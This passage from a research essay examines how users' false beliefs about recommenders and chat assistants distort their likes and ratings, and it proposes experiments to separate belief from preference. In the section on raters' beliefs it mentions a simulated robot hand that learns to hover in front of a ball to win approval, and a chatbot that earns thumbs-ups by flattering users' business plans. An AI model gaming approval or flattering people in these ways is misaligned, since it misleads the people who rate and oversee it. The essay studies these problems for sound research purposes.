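An explanation can become false when engineers change the system, and people may keep acting on it. AuPair's users remembered their lesson for five days, which helps only while the lesson is true. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI returned for another session and learned that their choices would no longer train anything. They kept choosing as they had before, which suggests that a correction can fail to change people's habits even when they receive it.

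A message to users may help change the system it describes, because the recommender learns from how they respond. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* gives indirect evidence from a campaign that showed people clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, probably because viewers wanted to watch celebrity videos.

One way to limit the problem is to teach facts that rarely change, such as whether a rating affects only the rater's account, and leave out the exact weights. Another is to keep correcting people's beliefs as they use the system. Platforms could adapt the design in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), in which people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle over as many as 25 rounds and state each time what they intend it to learn. One group then sees a score for the mismatch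 between that intention and what the robot learned. A platform could similarly ask what a person meant by "Not interested" and show what it had recorded. Some platforms already do part of this with feed controls that let people write what they want.

### Short explanations and new mistakes

A true but incomplete explanation can create a false belief. In the music player experiment, people who read that listening time counted gave fewer likes and dislikes, though nobody had told them that ratings counted for less. People can also become more confident in such beliefs over time. In the AuPair study, the untaught group rated their confidence in their understanding at 4.5 out of 7 after the basic tutorial. Five days later they rated it at 5.25, about the same as the taught group did, although their answers hadn't significantly improved.

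Some false theories do no harm. In the study by Popowski and colleagues, about 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of rankings correctly with a theory that matched the rule barely or not at all. Someone might think a feed ranks posts by views when it really uses likes, and still be right most of the time because popular posts have plenty of both. For feedback, the important thing is that people correctly predict what their own clicks will do. A designer can test an explanation by asking readers to make those predictions and say how sure they are, much as Kulesza and colleagues did. If readers are confident and wrong, the explanation needs rewriting. If no short explanation passes the test, the designer may have to simplify what the button does.

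## Which data separate a mistaken belief from a preference

Quizzing people about a button can show that they misunderstand it. It takes more data to show that the misunderstanding changed their feedback and misled a system that learned from it. Suppose a viewer skips a cookery video because they expect watching it to fill their feed with cookery. Besides recording the skip, a researcher needs to know what the viewer expected, to rule out plain dislike, and how the feed would really have responded, to tell whether the viewer was wrong. The researcher also needs a separate measure of how much the viewer would have enjoyed the video, to tell how far off the system's estimate is.

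### Four measurements that rarely come together

Studies of real feeds and assistants usually lack at least one of these four measurements, or have only a rough version of it. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) includes all four in a small experiment on a robot that fetches coffee.

| Study | Belief | System's real response | Behaviour | Separate measure of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
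| Eslami and colleagues: Facebook's feed | Asked | Hidden posts shown, effect of a like unknown | Reported by email | Partly: people re-sorted friends and posts |
| Mozilla: YouTube's buttons | Asked, in general terms | Measured | Logged | None |
| Vera and Ghosh: TikTok | Asked | Not measured | Described in interviews | Stated in interviews |
| Cen and colleagues: music player | Set by a message, not checked | Known (songs were random) | Logged | None |
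| Chuai and colleagues: hidden likes on X | Asked in a separate survey | Known change to who sees likes | Logged as totals | None |
| Zhang and colleagues: early ChatGPT | Asked | Partly known from company policy | Described in interviews | None |
| O'Brien and colleagues: chatbot logs | Inferred from requests | Known | Logged | None |
| OpenAI: the April 2025 update | Not reported | Partly described | Logged | None published |
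| Kulesza and colleagues: AuPair radio | Tested with a quiz | Known | Logged | Satisfaction with whole playlists |
| Gong and Zhang: coffee robot | Asked | Set by the researchers | Ratings recorded | Asked before the ratings |

AuPair comes closest among the systems people used for their own enjoyment. But satisfaction with a playlist doesn't show whether someone enjoyed a particular song they marked down. It also helps if all the measurements come from the same people. The study of hidden likes surveyed a small group of X users but counted everyone's likes, so nobody can match a user's beliefs to that user's likes.

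In the coffee experiment, some people saw a humanoid robot and others saw a robot on wheels. When it rained, the robot could get wet, or it could hold an umbrella and risk spilling the coffee. Before the demonstrations, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they thought a spill was and how much they minded the robot getting wet. People who saw the humanoid thought a spill was more likely (3.58, against 2.92 for the wheeled robot), although the researchers had set up the task so that the humanoid spilled less. They also minded more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

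Participants then rated seven demonstrations. A method that assumed participants knew the real risk of a spill inferred from the ratings that they minded more about the wheeled robot getting wet, the opposite of what they had said. A method that estimated beliefs and preferences together got the direction of both comparisons right.

Only 12 people per robot gave usable answers, and the check used group averages, so it can't show that the method was right about any one person. Gong and Zhang also concede that several combinations of belief and preference can fit the same ratings. They select one by assuming the form of the answer in advance.

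### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

Reddy and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by working in two stages. They first watch people pursue goals the researchers already know, and infer what those people believe about the effects of their actions. They then assume the same beliefs when they infer the goals behind other behaviour.

The method assumes that people choose well by their own lights. Let *s* be the current situation, *a* an action and *s*′ the situation that follows. *R* is the immediate reward, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Then:

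*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [ *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ* · *V*(*s*′) ]

*V*(*s*) = log( sum of e^*Q*(*s*, *a*) over all available actions )

The first line is the soft Bellman equation. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where the person expects to end up, based on their own beliefs about what follows from each action. The second line gives the value of a situation as a softened maximum of the values of its actions. If two actions are worth 3 and 0, the situation is worth about 3.05, slightly more than its best action. As in the choice rule for clicks, people take each action with a probability proportional to e^*Q*.

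Standard methods infer a person's rewards from their actions by assuming the person knows the real effects of those actions. If the person misjudges those effects, these methods treat the resulting mistakes as evidence of what the person wants. Reddy and colleagues instead start with known rewards and search for the beliefs about those effects that make the observed actions most probable, with a penalty for action values that violate the Bellman equation.

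A single task isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs. Suppose someone in a corridor presses the left button to reach a target at the left end. They may understand the buttons, or they may think both buttons lead left. If they press the right button when the target moves to the right end, the second belief no longer fits, because someone who held it would have no reason to favour either button. Each new goal rules out more beliefs, because the method requires one set of beliefs to explain all the tasks.

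In a simulated grid of 49 cells, the researchers scrambled the users' beliefs about which button did what. The method estimated these beliefs more accurately when more of the users' goals were known. After learning the beliefs, it could infer what the simulated users wanted on a new task, where a standard method failed. A third method, which tried to learn beliefs and wants at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the method that learned beliefs first.

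### The Lunar Lander study

The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Twelve people played it, with nine landing sites as the known goals. The method searched 100 random versions of the game's physics for the one in which their choices would have made the most sense. The best match was slower than the real game, meaning people played as if they had more time and gravity were weaker.

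The researchers then used this result to help players. When a player fired a thruster, the system worked out where the player expected the craft to go and took whatever action would bring it there in the real game. Players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

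This is good evidence that the estimate was useful, but weaker evidence that it described what players believed, because nobody asked them how fast they thought the game was. A player who knows the true speed but can't react in time would play the same way. Reddy and colleagues similarly note that people with perfect knowledge may still plan with a simplified picture because the full one is too demanding. Assistance helps both kinds of player, but a better explanation of the game would help only those who had misjudged it. The evidence that the method can recover unknown preferences comes only from the simulation, since the study with people didn't test this.

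### Why a feed is harder to study than a game

Everyone who plays Lunar Lander wants to land, but people open a feed for many reasons, and preference learning is meant to infer what they want from it.

Researchers could separate beliefs from preferences by setting the users' goals themselves. They might pay people to fill a new account with gardening videos as fast as possible, then with motor racing, and then to remove the gardening videos. Haupt and colleagues did something close to this when they asked which videos people would watch to get more sport, and the answers revealed theories about gender that ordinary viewing would have hidden. But people probably plan harder when given a task than they do in everyday use, so the exercise shows what they believe but not how often they act on it.

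The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, which is reasonable for someone who has practised a game. But a YouTube viewer who presses "Not interested" and sees the videos return may believe one thing about the button in March and another in April. If a researcher pools data from both months, the estimate may describe a belief the viewer never held.

Finally, the method assumes that researchers know the real effects of actions or can learn them separately. A lander's thruster does the same thing in every round, but a recommender retrains on new data, so a like may bring five similar videos this week and two the next, partly because of the user's own earlier likes. Lunar Lander players also seem to have shared a misjudgement. The researchers based each player's assistance on earlier players' rounds, and got the same result when they later fitted the method to the player's own rounds.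 Feed users hold many different theories about how the feed works, so an estimate based on one person's clicks may be useless for the next.

### Two equations for User A

In the example of the two users with the same click rate, User A's clicks revealed only a sum of −1.5. Suppose that a researcher now asks A how many extra videos a click brings, and A says five. This gives one equation in two unknowns:

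*r* + 5*v* = −1.5

Several combinations would fit. The user might enjoy the video (*r* = 1) and dislike each extra video (−0.5), feel neutral about the video (*r* = 0) and dislike each extra one less (−0.3), or dislike the video (*r* = −1.5) and not mind the extras.

The researcher then observes A in a session where A knows that clicks have no effect on later videos. Because *b* is zero, the sum is *r*. A clicks on 73% of comparable videos, so *r* is 1 and *v* is (−1.5 − 1) / 5 = −0.5. With 100 comparable videos in each session, the 95% confidence interval for *v* would be about ±0.13 around the estimate.

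User B's clicks stay the same, so the researcher learns nothing about *v* for B, whose choices never depended on it.

The solution for A needs A's tastes to stay the same between the sessions, A to believe the announcement, and the number five to be the expectation that A really acts on. When one of these fails, the errors differ:

| What goes wrong | Estimated *r* | Estimated *v* | True values |
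|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −0.5 | *r* = 1, *v* = −0.5 |
| A half believes the announcement and still expects 2.5 extras | −0.25 | −0.25 | *r* = 1, *v* = −0.5 |
| A is tired in the second session and enjoys the videos less | 0.5 | −0.4 | *r* = 1 at first, then 0.5; *v* = −0.5 |
| A says five but acts on an expectation of three | 1 | −0.5 | *r* = 1, *v* = −0.83 |

Doubt about the announcement is most harmful because it makes A appear to dislike a video that A enjoys. A wrong answer about the number of extras doesn't change the estimate of enjoyment. If a company only wants to know what A enjoys, it is therefore more important that A believes the announcement than that the company forecasts the number of extras precisely.

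A third session could test the rule itself. If A is told that a click brings exactly two extras and believes it, the sum should be 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and A should click half the time. A different rate would suggest that A's tastes had shifted, or that A minds the first extra video much more than the fifth. But this test can miss A's doubt about the announcements. If A's estimate always moves only halfway from five to the announced number, A expects 3.5 extras and the true sum is −0.75. The mistaken estimates in the table's second row also predict −0.75, so the test would not reveal the error. Detecting it requires asking A again, after each announcement, how many extras a click will bring.

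Several sets of rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and any method of choosing among them relies on a model of how people act, which will be somewhat wrong in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse both problems in general form in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from several standard models before the conclusions about rewards fail.

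### Making the belief cancel out

Researchers can also keep the consequences but make them equal. If A chooses between two videos and knows that the same feed will follow either one, A's expectations about the feed give no reason to pick one over the other, so the choice depends only on which video A would enjoy more. The comparison shows which video A prefers, but not whether A would rather watch neither.

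*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models how people choose between short paths taken by a robot. A path's score is the reward collected along it plus the value the person places on where it ends, which depends on their beliefs. Someone who wants the robot to reach a treasure on the right may prefer a path to the left because they mistakenly think that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid will reappear on the right. A method that assumes the person understands the grid would infer that something valuable lies on the left. In the paper's model, the choice instead reflects what the person expects to happen after the path ends.

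They simulated two people who wanted the robot in the same corner of a 25-cell grid, but only one of them thought it could pass through walls. The method recovered the same goal from both without being told what either person believed. It could do this because a cell sometimes lay in the middle of a path and sometimes at its end, so the data separated the cell's reward from the person's hopes about what came next. User A's clicks contained no such variation, so this result doesn't contradict the problem with User A.

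The method learned slowly when the paths in each comparison ended in different places. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more when the simulated person's expectations mattered more to their choices. Comparing paths with the same ending sped up learning, most of all when expectations mattered a lot. A service could offer such pairs in its feed, but only by promising that tomorrow's videos won't depend on today's choice, so A would have to trust the service here too.

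### What raters believe about the AI

Research on RLHF has begun to model raters' beliefs as well, though mostly their beliefs about the AI they are judging.

A rater may be wrong about what the AI did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. An algorithm that attributes the approval to what happened will learn to hover the hand in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose attributing the approval to what the rater thought had happened, which would teach the algorithm that grasping is good.

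In Lang and Forré's theory, a rating is the sum of the features the rater believes are present, each multiplied by how much the rater values it. Suppose a user assumes every confident answer from a chatbot is correct, and scores such answers 3. From that score, we can infer only what confidence and correctness are worth together. If the same user gives a 2 to a hesitant answer they believe is correct, then correctness is worth 2 and confidence is worth 1. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the examples vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The paper is theoretical, and applying it would require knowing what raters believe. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might help represent those beliefs.

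This theory fits well when a user values good business plans but gives a chatbot a thumbs-up because they believe its mistaken praise of their own.

A rater may also be wrong about what the AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference may send a clumsy car over the edge. Suppose a safe arrival by the cliff road is worth 1, a fall −1 and the inland road 0. If the rater thinks the car will arrive safely 90% of the time, they will value the cliff road at 0.8. If it actually does so 40% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2, and the rater should have chosen the inland road.

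The paper proves that, in a simple setting with error-free ratings of single moves, the trained system loses at most *δ* / (1 − *γ*) if the rater misjudges the value of a move by *δ*. When *γ* is 0.9, the system could lose up to five points from a misjudgement of half a point.

In its simulations, accurate beliefs mostly led to higher scores. When half of the simulated agent's moves were subject to random error, ratings that allowed for this led to an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for ratings that assumed perfect play. But when only a tenth of moves were subject to error, ratings that assumed perfect play led to a higher average score (3.11) than ratings that allowed for the errors (1.47).

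The same paper reports an experiment in which people chose between pairs of driving videos. Beforehand, some watched a car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others saw neither video. The final analysis included 46 people per group. Those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw neither video.

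Dandekar and colleagues interpret this as an effect of beliefs about the car. In written comments, participants who had seen the crashes described the car's skills less favourably, which supports this interpretation. But watching a crash may also make a person care more about safety, whichever car is driving. The experiment didn't separately measure how much people valued caution, so it can't rule out a change in preference. The analysis also dropped 113 of the 259 participants and kept only answers given with extreme confidence. Both filters came after the videos, so the videos could have affected who passed them.

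A larger trial measured people's beliefs as well as their feedback. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) taught 211 people how movement worked in a grid, then used written instructions to change that understanding. The instructions affected feedback partly through people's understanding of the grid, whether people compared paths, corrected them or used an off switch. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the beliefs people formed after reading them, so the analysis has to assume that nothing else, such as how carefully someone reads, affected both the beliefs and the feedback.

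None of these models includes a rater's beliefs about what the rating will do. The doctors who thought their ratings tuned only their own assistants could still have judged every answer correctly and known exactly what the AI could do. A model of their feedback would need another term for that belief, like the *b*·*v* in the choice rule.

### What each kind of data can settle

| Design | What it identifies | Main bias | Cost |
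|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned descriptions of the system | Whether beliefs change feedback on average | People may doubt the description or try to please the researcher | Low |
| Choices without consequences | Enjoyment of the item itself | Doubt about the promise, or careless choices | The recommender can't learn from them |
| Predictions of the next feed | The effect a person expects | The question may create the belief | Interrupts people |
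| Logged changes to the algorithm | The system's real response | Users may not notice, and other things change too | Low for a platform, but outsiders need access |
| Later satisfaction surveys | Whether people valued what they saw | Few people answer, and memory fades | Interrupts people |
| Stated reasons for a rating | The motive a person is aware of | People may not know or admit their reasons | Fewer people may rate |

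Randomised descriptions are much more informative if researchers also ask people what they believe afterwards. Suppose a message lowers the average number of extras people expect from five to three, and the log-odds of a click rise from −1.5 to −0.5. Each expected extra then lowers the log-odds by about 0.5. If half of the people ignore the message, the average expectation falls only to four and the log-odds rise only to about −1, so the estimate per extra stays the same. Disbelief in the message therefore makes the effect smaller but doesn't bias the estimate. The estimate is biased if people click differently to please the researcher, because the message then affects clicks other than by changing what people expect. The music experiment did not ask people what they believed afterwards.

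When researchers offer users choices that have no consequences, they have to describe those choices honestly. They can promise that a click won't affect later recommendations, but not that it will go unrecorded, because they need the record for their study. This promise removes the motive to protect one's feed, but someone who fears that other people will see the click will still hold back, as they might in a private browser window.

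Questions about the next feed work best when they are concrete. For example, researchers could ask, "Out of the next 50 videos, how many will be about cookery if you like this one, and how many if you don't?" The difference between the two answers is *b*, the effect the user expects the like to have. Because interviews can give people theories they didn't already have, researchers could question only a random half of the participants and check whether the other half clicks differently.

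A platform can measure how its feed actually responds to likes by ignoring a small random share of them and comparing the feeds that follow. Changes that a platform makes for everyone are less useful, because the feed changes at the same time as users' beliefs about it, and many users may never hear of the change, as happened when X hid likes.

Users can report directly what they value in a satisfaction survey, but they may also use their answers to steer the feed. Someone who enjoyed a video but doesn't want more like it has a reason to give it three stars if they think five will bring more. Platforms should therefore promise users that their answers won't affect the feed, and ask separately whether they enjoyed the video and whether they want more like it. A person who answers yes to the first question and no to the second is in User A's position.

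Asking users why they gave a rating can distinguish a thumbs-up meant as thanks from one meant as a vote on the model, which a log of ratings can't do. The reasons they give will miss habits they don't notice. Users also rarely rate chat answers, and a compulsory follow-up question could make ratings even rarer, so it would be better to ask after a random tenth of ratings and let people skip the question.

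### A study for a feed

One experiment could collect all four measurements from the same people. Suppose 600 volunteers use a short-video app for four weeks, and the researchers control its recommender. For half of the volunteers, a like leads to one extra similar video in the next 50, and for the rest it leads to five. Half of each group reads the true number, and the other half reads nothing about it. In some randomly chosen sessions, likes have no effect on later videos, and the app tells everyone this at the start.

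The researchers would record:

- predictions of what a like will bring, from a random half of the volunteers, in both kinds of session
- every like, skip and dwell time
- the real effect of a like, by ignoring a random few
- enjoyment the next day, for a random sample of videos that includes skipped ones, with a separate question about wanting more

The main comparison is between how often volunteers like videos in ordinary sessions and in sessions where likes have no consequences, grouped by what they predicted. Volunteers who expect many extras and don't want them should like more videos once the consequences are gone, while those who use likes to get more of a subject should like fewer. The question about wanting more is needed to separate these groups, because an average across both might show no change.

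The next-day scores provide a second test. If people who expect unwanted extras are withholding likes from videos they enjoy, the videos they left unliked in ordinary sessions should score higher than those left unliked by people who expect no effect. Comparing people who read the true number with those who didn't would then show whether correcting a belief brings likes closer to the scores.

Some results would count against the belief explanation. Suppose that people who expect five extras and people who expect none both like 10% of videos in ordinary sessions and 14% in sessions without consequences. Fear of extras can't explain the second group's rise, so the announcement probably just encourages people to press more freely. If their unliked videos also get the same scores the next day, people aren't hiding much enjoyment by withholding likes. It would count equally against the belief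 explanation if predictions fell to zero in the sessions without consequences but likes didn't change.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, such as a rise from 10% to 12%, the researchers would need about 3,800 videos in each kind of session, even if every press were independent. Presses by the same person aren't independent, so recruiting more people would help more than showing each person more videos.

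### A study for an assistant

For a chat assistant, the main uncertainty is whose answers a rating changes. Researchers could randomly assign people to three versions of the same assistant. In one, a rating adds a note to the assistant's memory of the rater and affects only that person's later chats. In another, it helps train a model that all participants will use in the study's second month. In the third, researchers read the rating, but it changes no one's answers. The researchers tell each participant truthfully how their version uses ratings, so the study needs no deception.

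Participants would use the assistant for their own work and ask it to assess a few business plans supplied by the researchers, for which everyone would get the same prepared answers, some flattering and some candid. The researchers would log every rating, ask participants what they expect a thumbs-up to change, and request a reason after a random tenth of ratings. To measure what the ratings actually change, they could send the same prompts with and without the saved note, and train a second copy of the shared model without the participants' ratings, which would be the most expensive part of the study. A week later, participants would choose between a flattering and a candid answer to each plan, knowing that no system would learn from the choice.

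Someone may reward flattery because they expect more encouragement in their own chats, and withhold a thumbs-up from blunt criticism that they found useful. Others may simply enjoy flattery. These possibilities predict different results:

| Lead of flattering answers in thumbs-ups | Choice a week later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large when ratings affect the rater's own chats, small when they change nothing | Candid answers do at least as well | Expectations about the rating |
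| The same in all three versions | Flattering | People prefer flattery |
| The same in all three versions | Candid | People enjoy flattery at first and later think better of it |

The results in the second and third rows would count against the belief explanation only if participants' stated expectations differed between versions. If everyone still thought that thumb ratings tuned their own chats, an equal lead across versions would show only that the explanations given to participants hadn't changed their beliefs.

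Researchers could collect the same data to test the example of the doctors. They could have specialists rate technical and plain answers, then compare the ratings that affect only the specialists' own chats with those that train the shared model. If the specialists reward jargon only in their own chats, it would be worth telling raters whose answers they are shaping. If they reward it just as much when they know that patients will read the answers, telling them won't help, and the company should ask patients to rate the answers instead.
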